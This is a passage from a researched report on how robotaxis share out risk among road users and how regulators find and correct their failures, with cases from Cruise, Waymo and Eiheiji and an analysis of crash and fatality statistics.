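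The usual objection is that such dilemmas almost never happen. Awad and colleagues reply that society needs to agree on a rule in advance, however rare they are. Kirchmair (2023) also argues in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the law should settle them, because companies have no right to make life-and-death choices for the public and because even extraordinary events will occur over enough miles.

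But Kirchmair warns against using tram stories to decide how the car should share out risk. Foot was writing about the ethics of abortion, and she and her critic Judith Jarvis Thomson took the right answer to each story for granted. They wanted to explain why people accept diverting a tram to save five lives but reject pushing a man off a bridge to stop it, when one person dies and five are saved in both cases. A survey that asks people to compare groups of victims can easily miss the reason they judge the two cases differently.

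The rarity of crash dilemmas matters less once the question includes ordinary driving. Suppose each car in a fleet of 100 robotaxis passes 50 cyclists a day, which is about 1.8 million passes a year for the fleet. If the chance of hitting the cyclist is 1 in 10 million with a wide gap and 3 in 10 million with a narrow one, the narrow gap would lead the fleet to hit a cyclist about every two years rather than about every five and a half. The company's choice of gap therefore affects how many cyclists get hurt, even though no car faces a choice between two deaths. Awad and colleagues themselves call possible harm the more common case.

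### What governments have answered

Germany was the first country to produce official guidelines. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of 14 that included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, wrote 20 rules. It gave priority to preventing dilemmas through defensive driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. If a crash is unavoidable, the car must sacrifice property and animals before people, and it may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

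The commission was less clear about whether the number of victims should matter. It banned offsetting victims against one another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Kirchmair traces this ambiguity to a disagreement among the members. They cited a constitutional court ruling on hijacked aircraft, under which the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. They also considered that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so software that lowers everybody's risk equally is in everybody's interest, including that of the people it later harms.

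That second argument suits everyday driving, but the condition about equal reductions is hard to meet. A cyclist who never rides in a robotaxi is exposed to its risks but gets none of its convenience, so she has less reason to accept a rule that lowers only the total risk.

Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles adopted the less controversial rules. The car's accident-avoidance system must put human life first, and when harm to human life is unavoidable, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. The Library of Congress (2021) lists age, sex and constitution as examples. The law does not mention offsetting, so it neither requires nor forbids a car to hit one person instead of five. Kirchmair considers this gap the law's main weakness as a model for other countries, and argues that the European Convention on Human Rights at least does not prohibit saving the greater number.

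The ban on weighing people by age applies only when a death or injury is unavoidable. A car can still slow down more for a child on the pavement than for an adult, as a careful driver would.

An expert group appointed by the European Commission, which made 20 advisory recommendations in 2020, treated the crash dilemma as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. According to *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), the group also wanted vulnerable road users to be protected about as well as everyone else. To protect a cyclist as well as a van's occupants, a car must leave the cyclist more room, because the cyclist has no airbag.

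Britain may turn a similar idea into a test for authorisation. The ten draft safety principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) include avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Another is that vehicles should be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people. In the department's earlier call for evidence, 85% of the 59 people and organisations that answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness. The department counted no disability groups among the 65 organisations that took part.

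Much depends on the meaning of "disproportionate". Suppose robotaxis cut serious injuries to car occupants in a city from 100 a year to 40, while those to cyclists rise from 10 to 12. Total serious injuries across the two groups would fall by more than half, but those to cyclists would rise by 20%. The draft does not settle whether that would be acceptable. The department rejected a numerical target, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Significant results for cyclists alone would be even harder to get, since they are involved in only some of the crashes. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation was due to close on 9 September and the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

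### A planner that weighs risk

Geisslinger and colleagues turned these principles into open-source software. Their planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and estimates the risk each path poses to each person. Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The harm estimate is fitted to American crash records and depends on mass, speed, and the angle and area of impact. It ignores age and gender. Mass matters because a collision changes the lighter party's speed more. If a 1,900 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kg with her bicycle, her speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5.

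The planner then gives each path a risk score, and a lower score is better:

J = wB·JB + wE·JE + wM·JM − wB·JR

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| JB | Average risk across everyone in the scene |
| JE | Average difference in risk between any two people |
| JM | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely |
| JR | The part of the risk that people are responsible for themselves |
| wB, wE, wM | How much each principle counts |

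The planner first rules out any path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level. It then compares the remaining paths on risk score, speed and comfort. If every path exceeds the maximum, it compares them on risk score alone.

### Path A or path B?

Suppose a robotaxi is about to overtake a cyclist. Path A stays close to her and away from oncoming traffic, while path B gives her more room but moves the car nearer to the oncoming lane. The example uses risks far higher than those in normal driving to keep the arithmetic simple.

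| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Total risk | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Average risk (JB) | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Difference in risk (JE) | 0.018 | 0 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.020 | 0.014 |

A car that minimises total risk takes path A, which causes the least harm over many trips. A car that protects whoever is worst off takes path B. The argument for path B is that the passenger chose the ride and benefits from it, while the cyclist did neither. But path B raises the passenger's risk sevenfold to cut the cyclist's by 30%, which many people would find excessive.

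In Geisslinger and colleagues' formula, the choice of path depends on the weights. If the formula counts only the average risk and the difference in risk, it selects path A when the weight on equality is less than a sixth of the weight on average risk, and path B otherwise. An engineer who changes these weights can therefore shift risk from one person to another wherever the fleet drives.

Their term for the worst-off person adds a complication because it depends only on how severe the harm would be, not how likely it is. The cyclist's risk of 0.020 on path A could be a 4% chance of harm rated 0.5, and her risk of 0.014 on path B a 2% chance of harm rated 0.7. If the passenger would be less badly hurt than the cyclist on both paths, this term favours path A, even though the cyclist's risk is higher there.

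Responsibility also changes the result. If the cyclist has just run a red light and the software counts only half her risk in the average, it chooses path A whenever the weight on equality is below a quarter, instead of a sixth. The planner never discounts anyone's risk completely, but Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life. The same problem arises with a child too young to know the rules, and a discount would give her less protection because of a mistake she could not help.

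Staying behind the cyclist is often the best option. If this exposed each person to a risk of 0.001 and the maximum acceptable risk were 0.01, the planner would reject both A and B and wait. Waiting would delay the passenger and, to some extent, the traffic behind. The maximum may therefore matter more than the weights, but Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value for it. They want society to agree on the settings, but also consider user choice important. Those aims conflict if a passenger in a hurry can choose how much danger the cyclist faces.

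They compared their planner with a "selfish" one that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three through 2,000 simulated scenes from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded and some invented to be dangerous. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, their planner left the car's occupants with about the same risk as the selfish one and put much less risk on other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

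The simulated crashes gave less support, because the total harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of crashes. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, so the tests left out the responsibility term. The three remaining principles had equal weights, so the results don't show which one helped most.

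*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that planners usually define risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle itself. It proposes a planner that can minimise risk from any road user's point of view.

Commercial fleets increasingly rely on learned planners, which may contain no explicit weights for different road users' risk. These planners still distribute risk through the gaps they leave when passing, which they copy from human drivers, but nobody at the company has had to write down how the risk should be shared.

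### People the car does not detect

A planner cannot weigh the risk to someone the car has failed to detect, so software that detects some groups of people less reliably exposes them to more danger, even if the planner gives everyone's risk equal weight. Lim and Taeihagh (2019) listed bias among the ethical problems of automated vehicles. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) tested leading detectors and found that they performed clearly worse on children.

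The gap persisted in later models. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors and found a miss rate 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. All eight did worse on children, each by a statistically significant margin.

One likely cause is size, since children tend to take up less of the image, as do the pedestrians that detectors miss. At 30 metres, a child 1.1 metres tall appears as small in a camera image as a 1.8-metre adult does at 49 metres. If a detector only picks up pedestrians who appear at least that large, a car approaching at 50 km/h detects the child about 1.4 seconds later than it would detect the adult, which leaves it 19 metres less in which to stop.

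The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. In 2019, researchers at Georgia Tech found that detectors were about five percentage points less accurate on pedestrians with darker skin in a set of American street images. The first version of *Bias Behind the Wheel* reported a gap of 7.52% between pedestrians with light and dark skin, but the revised version emphasizes age.

These studies used public models and separate camera images. A robotaxi such as Waymo's also has lidar, which measures shape regardless of skin tone, and it tracks people from one moment to the next. Repeated images help less than they would if detection errors were independent, because a child who is too small to detect in one image is almost the same size in the next. With independent errors, a detector that missed a child in half of all images, at ten images a second, would miss her for a whole second only about once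 in a thousand times. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, so the results may be more relevant to them.

Companies also have far more training data than academics, and may have fixed the problem. Outsiders cannot tell, because the companies do not publish detection rates by age or skin tone. The studies are a good reason to test the fleets, but they cannot show how often a particular robotaxi misses a child. Some respondents to the British call for evidence said there was little direct evidence on automated vehicles. Others pointed out that test dummies do not reflect the variety of people on the street, including wheelchair users and people with guide dogs.

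### Whom do customers want protected?

In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of others. They wanted other people to buy such cars, but preferred to ride in one that always protected its passengers. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring the sacrifice. A carmaker that shares risk fairly could therefore lose customers to one that favours its passengers.

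That year a Mercedes representative reportedly suggested that its cars would put their occupants first, though the company denied having such a policy. Germany responded with what Kirchmair calls the "Mercedes rule" in its 2022 ordinance on driverless vehicles. When a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people, it may not give those people lower priority than its occupants.

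Robotaxis change this incentive. Passengers don't buy the car, and before a ten-minute ride they are unlikely to ask how it weighs risks. The operator may also have to pay for injuries inside and outside the car, which gives it a reason to prevent both. But passengers notice slow trips and sudden braking, and can switch to a competitor. A cyclist is not a customer, and unless she is hurt or complains, the company may never learn how close its car came to her. Commercial pressure is therefore more likely to affect how long the car waits behind her than whom it would save in a crash.

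### Does any regulator check?

Germany comes closest. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that contains the Mercedes rule, requires a car to detect other people, animals and objects, weigh the risks to everyone affected, predict what they will do, and choose a suitable manoeuvre. The KBA, the federal vehicle authority, may issue an operating permit only if the vehicle meets these requirements, and can demand access to the maker's software and algorithms once vehicles are on the market.

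The ordinance requires the car to assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 m/s², one of the numbers that other countries leave to companies. The earlier following-distance example used 8 m/s² for the car in front. Using 10 m/s² instead would lengthen the minimum gap from 24.9 to about 27.3 metres.

But it sets no method for weighing risks between people. If path A came before the KBA, the company could argue that it had counted the cyclist and the passenger equally and chosen the path with the lowest total risk. An assessor could reply that the cyclist ends up with ten times the passenger's risk. The Mercedes rule forbids ranking the cyclist below the passenger, but it doesn't settle which argument is right. The KBA had issued no Level 4 operating permit by April 2026, so it had not yet had to decide this question in a completed case.

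The EU's 2022 approval rules contain similar bans on weighing personal characteristics and on putting occupants first. When the Commission was drafting the rules, ETSC objected that the proposed tests dealt mainly with other vehicles and gave too little attention to pedestrians and cyclists. A ban has little effect if the tests rarely include cyclists. The United States has no federal rule on how a robotaxi should divide risk between its passengers and other people.

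A regulator could start checking how a car shares out risk without settling the philosophical question or seeing the weights the car uses. It could run the same crossing test with dummies of an adult, a child and a wheelchair user, and compare how early the car slows down for each. It could also ask for the distances at which a fleet passes cyclists, which the cars' sensors already measure. If a car begins to brake 49 metres from an adult but only 30 metres from a child, the company would have to explain why, whether or not anyone had programmed the difference.

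## How are failures found and corrected after launch?

No American regulator routinely runs tests like that. Officials mostly learn how a robotaxi drives after it is on the street, often from someone who saw it do something wrong, and then decide how hard to press the company.

### From a question to a suspension

Regulators' mildest tool is a request for information. NHTSA can send one to any manufacturer, and California's agencies can question the companies they license. On 20 November 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the start and end of the school day. Four days later, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

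According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA may learn of a possible defect from manufacturers, consumers, dealers, police or online reports, and it chooses which ones to pursue. Its defect investigations generally last 4 to 18 months, and the cars normally keep driving in the meantime. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal body, can also investigate, but it can only make recommendations.

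A recall is a formal admission that a vehicle has a safety defect, and it requires the manufacturer to provide a remedy. A robotaxi company owns its fleet and sends the remedy to every car as new software, sometimes weeks before it files the recall. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves, because NHTSA has to go through a long procedure to order one. The duty to report begins only when the company decides that it has a safety defect, which can be well after its engineers find the fault.

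Only an authority that issues permits can limit or suspend them. California can do both, while Georgia has no robotaxi permit to take away.

| Tool | Who may use it | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | NHTSA; state agencies | Days to send, often weeks to answer |
| Defect investigation | NHTSA | 4 to 18 months |
| Recall by software update | The company, or NHTSA by order | Days or weeks once a fix exists |
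| Permit limit | Authorities that issue permits | Days |
| Permit suspension | Authorities that issue permits | Immediate once ordered |

The company itself can act faster than any of them, since it can take its whole fleet off the road in an evening.

California expanded its enforcement powers over driverless cars in April 2026. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gained new ways to enforce its rules, and police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks the law. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars enter an area closed by emergency officials may have its permit restricted or suspended.

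### Cruise and the missing part of the story

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but ran her over, and then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, driving about six metres at up to 7 mph with the woman trapped underneath.

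Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car that stops in its lane creates a new hazard. Here, pulling over caused further injury because the software had misidentified what the car had hit and did not detect where she was.

Cruise met officials the next day. A review Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that its staff had planned to play the video without describing what it showed. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. The company's first written crash report to NHTSA also left it out. The DMV said it learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the whole video at the first meeting.

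The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash but only 11 days after it received the footage. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision. General Motors closed Cruise before it resumed commercial driverless service, so no one learned whether the fix would have worked.

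Cruise's crash gave the state a strong reason to act, but officials can learn little from one incident about how often a fleet makes mistakes. The DMV based its order on the company's conduct as well as the car's. A permit system depends on what companies tell officials, and an agency cannot trust the next report if it lets a company that left out the worst part of a crash keep its permit.

### The car that stopped for the bus and then left

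American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars would stop, or begin to stop, and then drive on while the lights were still flashing.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off. Each rule was reasonable alone, but the software gave avoiding obstruction priority over waiting for the school bus.

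Waymo's monitoring detected a first case of a car passing a stopped school bus on 22 September, and outsiders noticed the problem around the same time. A car passed a school bus in Atlanta that month, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. The form for NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras that the school district had installed on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News.

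Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and sent it to the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD was not satisfied. Its lawyers counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the updates. One car had driven past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update.

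In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, according to the district's transport director, quoted in School Transportation News. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last of them had received the update.

The next failure had a different cause, a remote worker's wrong answer, which a software update to the car's priorities could not have prevented. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's driving system then sent its remote staff a prompt asking whether this was "a school bus with active signals". A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No",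 and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The cameras in Austin record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. At the 1.5 a week that the district had counted, Waymo would account for about 54 in a 36-week school year, or less than 1% of the total. Nobody can say whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than Austin's drivers without knowing what share of the traffic past those buses was Waymo's. But a software fault can appear in every car on the same day, and parents have some reason to expect a company to fix it once the company knows about it.

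US Senator Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate remote assistance after finding that companies' standards and staff qualifications varied widely. Germany's rule that the car must refuse a dangerous instruction might have helped in Austin, though a car that needs remote help to identify what is in front of it may not be able to tell whether that help is wrong.

By November 2026, NHTSA had returned to Waymo's school-bus violations with a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents it had collected came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo had said every car was fixed. Waymo told reporters that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is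 encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on a camera or a police officer being there.

### Does a changed driving model need fresh approval?

No official had to approve the August release before it reached cars in Texas and Georgia. An American company can put a new driving model into its whole fleet overnight, and the agency may first learn of a problem from the recall report.

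California reviews some changes after launch, but an ordinary software release for the same cars on the same streets does not need a new permit. In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's revised passenger safety plan for a wider operating area and a new vehicle, the Ojai (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The DMV had already approved both the area and the vehicle.

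Countries that apply UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, go further in regulating software updates. The EU has required it for all new cars since July 2024. A carmaker must first obtain a certificate, valid for three years, for the system it uses to manage updates. For each update, it must record which vehicles will receive it and assess whether it affects any function that an authority has approved. An identification number in the vehicle lets an inspector check which version of the approved software is running. If the update changes how an approved function performs, the carmaker must ask the authority to extend the approval before sending it out. Otherwise, it can send the update and keep the records. The car must also be able to return to a working version, or to a safe state, if an update fails partway.

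In Europe, a changed driving model needs new approval if it changes what the authority approved, and the maker is the first to judge whether it does. That works well for a headlamp controller but is harder for a driving network. In the August release, a change to prediction altered how the vehicles behaved around school buses, but an engineer filling in the form might have honestly described it as an improvement to forecasting.

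If every retraining counted as a change to the approved function, the authority would have to reassess the car many times a year, delaying each fix. Waymo needed 12 days to send out its school-bus update. Under a two-month review, the faulty version would have stayed on the road throughout, unless the authority let the company go back to the July version, which did not have the fault. Requiring companies to be able to go back quickly would take less work than fully reviewing every release, but it would help only with new faults, because older ones are in the previous version too.

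A short list of tests that every release must pass would also help, provided the tests run long enough. A car with the August software could have passed a test that only required it to stop for a school bus, because the fault appeared in the seconds after it stopped.

### Road works and the second freeway pause

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction began in Phoenix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned road works. A company safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars received information about closures.

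The problem recurred on 18 May, when seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo put this down to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. One passenger posted, "Genuinely thought we were about to die" (quoted in SFist, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June.

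The update went to all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June. It was meant to make them better at recognising construction zones, rank those zones above other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. According to the recall report, freeway driving resumed on 25 June, but Hubbard dates its return to about a month later, at the end of July.

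The fix lasted a few months at most. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. In the best-known case, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this to 5 November. Around the same time, a car on Highway 280 tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic.

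On 11 November, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit but left the rest of the service running, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A department spokesman told KQED that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

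The limit on the permit suits this kind of failure much better than a suspension would. It removed the dangerous situation within days and let people keep riding on city streets. It also means that Waymo must convince the DMV, at least in California, that its cars are ready to return to the freeway. After the May incidents, the company had decided that for itself. An Arizona official who wanted the same result would have to use the state's power over registrations.

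Waymo has no permanent remedy yet for the closed-lane problem that led it to recall 4,488 vehicles in November, so it is keeping the cars off freeways. It took a similar step in April, when its cars could slow for standing water on fast roads without fully stopping. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the interim remedy excluded more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded road. Restricting where and in what conditions the cars drive is the quickest correction available when nobody yet knows how to fix the software, and it is more dependable than an update that engineers have had a few weeks to test.

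### When the lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark and mobile networks failed in places. Waymo's cars began stopping in junctions and traffic lanes, and the company suspended service that evening.

Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), a car will occasionally send remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo counted 7,000 dark signals that its cars crossed successfully on the day of the power failure. But so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stood in the road while they waited for answers.

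A queue like this grows quickly. If ten people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, the team clears 20 a minute. If 30 come in each minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the latest one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. A check that makes a single car safer can therefore block traffic across a city when every car performs it at the same time.

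*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by San Francisco's transport planning authority (SFCTA), describes what city officials told a hearing in March 2026. Someone had to retrieve a Waymo by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably counts stoppages rather than cars, since World Auto Forum put Waymo's whole fleet, across five metropolitan areas, at just over 2,500.

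Waymo apologised at the hearing but declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had for each car, or when it would have enough. San Francisco had no power to demand this information, which would show whether the company could cope with an earthquake.

Waymo resumed service on the Sunday. On the Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025), it promised updates that would let its cars cross junctions without working traffic lights more decisively. That is probably right for a power cut, but it also means fewer human checks at those junctions. The company later said it had adjusted the software and trained more of its emergency hotline staff. One way to test these changes before the next large power cut would be a drill with a few hundred cars and a deliberately overloaded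 help desk.

### Fire engines, ambulances and a federal letter

San Francisco had been complaining since 2023 that robotaxis got in firefighters' way, but almost three years passed before NHTSA addressed the whole industry.

In a letter to all developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described "a clear pattern" over several months of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", the kind of fault that ISO 21448 covers. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

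In the letter, NHTSA named no company and ordered nothing. It asked developers to prioritize the problem and said it would arrange meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. That deadline applied only to scheduling the talks, though The Next Web's headline, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, made it sound like a deadline for fixes. Morrison told Claims Journal that crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off".

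The Eno Center for Transportation reports that a bill Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in late July would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how automated vehicles deal with emergency crews. Without such a standard, the agency has to argue in each case that a vehicle's behaviour amounts to a safety defect. That is harder when the car has not touched anyone and the person harmed is waiting for an ambulance several streets away.

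By the autumn there was little sign that the problem had been fixed. The car that tried to pass the police on Highway 280 did so four months after the letter. Waymo's other November recall, also of 4,488 vehicles, concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. According to Rivers, the company had fixed that fault before it filed the notice.

### A parked bicycle in Japan

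A driverless cart collided with a parked bicycle at Eiheiji on 29 October 2023, and the operator stopped the whole service even though the collision was minor. Investigators traced the cause to the camera software, which had been trained on too few images of bicycles standing without a rider. The developers retrained it before the carts returned.

The Japanese correction took about four and a half months, and residents had no service during that time because of a scratched bicycle. Waymo was back on San Francisco's streets the day after the power cut, before it had announced any remedy. Neither response seems proportionate to the danger. But the Japanese investigators published why the software missed the object, which outsiders don't know for most failures in American fleets, and the detector was retrained before the service carried passengers again.

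### Who noticed first?

| Case | Who noticed first | Time to the first correction | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise crash | Police and emergency crews, though not the dragging | 22 days to suspension | Unknown; no driverless return |
| School buses | Waymo's monitoring, bus cameras and the press | 44 days from first known case to the start of the update | No |
| Road works | Waymo, and later passengers | 9 days to the first freeway restriction | No; the state stepped in after seven months |
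| Power cut | Anyone on the street | Hours to pause; software changes followed | Untested on that scale |
| Emergency crews | San Francisco's firefighters | Almost three years to a federal letter | No |
| Eiheiji | The operator | Service stopped at once | Service resumed in March 2024 |

Waymo deserves some credit for its monitoring, which it used to find the first school-bus case before any citation and to report six Phoenix incidents that outsiders might never have linked. But the company then evaluated its own fixes and misjudged two of them. People with their own sources of evidence, such as the school district's cameras or police officers on the freeway, discovered both mistakes.

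No federal agency was looking for most of these failures. A federal order requires companies to report a crash if the ADS was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the impact, and these reports can arrive quickly. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report five days later. The order does not require a report when a car passes a school bus, drives through cones or blocks an ambulance without crashing. Of the five American cases, only Cruise's began with a crash that the order covered, and Cruise's report was incomplete.

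NHTSA already requires wider reporting from Zoox, which must report inappropriate stops too under the terms of its exemption. Extending that duty to every operator would require narrow categories, because no agency could read a report on every remote assistance stop. Useful categories would include entering a closed road, failing to stay stopped for a school bus, obstructing an emergency vehicle, and acting on a wrong answer from remote staff. Companies would still decide what to count, so an agency would need to check their reports against records from bus cameras, fire departments and road crews.

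## Do the data show that driverless cars are safe, and who can see them?

The school-bus and road-works failures show that Waymo's cars make dangerous mistakes, but not whether the cars hurt more or fewer people than human drivers would have. To find that out, researchers need the number of crashes, the miles driven, and human drivers' crash rate on the same streets. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies do not, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Nearly all the evidence on robotaxi crash rates therefore concerns Waymo.

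### How many miles without a death?

The 3/*n* rule from the left-turn safety case also applies to deaths. If human drivers' crashes kill r people per mile, an equally deadly fleet has about a 5% chance (e^(−3)) of driving 3/r miles without a death. A fleet must therefore drive about 3/r miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is less deadly than human drivers. At the commonly cited American rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 250 million miles.

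The national fatality rate has since fallen, which raises the requirement. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest estimate, and its *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives the full-year rates.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
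| 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | 273 million |
| January to June 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | 294 million |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It drove about 33 million more in California alone over the next three months, so its total has passed every figure in the table.

The 3/r rule only works if nobody has died, but people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, in what NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, according to the company. Boing Boing (2025) reported that another car then hit him and drove off. In Dallas, an SUV threw a pedestrian about nine metres into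 the path of a Waymo that had slowed to about 5 mph (EVWire).

A fair comparison counts every fatal crash that a vehicle was part of, whoever caused it. All three crashes therefore count, even though other drivers seem to have started them, because the human statistics also include many drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light. In four American urban areas, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been in about six fatal crashes over their 271.3 million miles.

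If Waymo's true count is three, that is half the human figure, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time by chance. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths. It reports deaths only within the category "serious injury or worse", where it had about 3 crashes against an expected 58. Waymo adds a crash to that category only after obtaining the police report, so some recent ones may be missing.

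### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence on injuries is much stronger. The main comparisons come from Waymo, from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), and from Waymo's work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

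| | Waymo's own figures | Teoh and colleagues | Swiss Re and Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind it | Waymo | IIHS, which paid for the study | Both companies, as authors |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021–2024 | 25.3 million |
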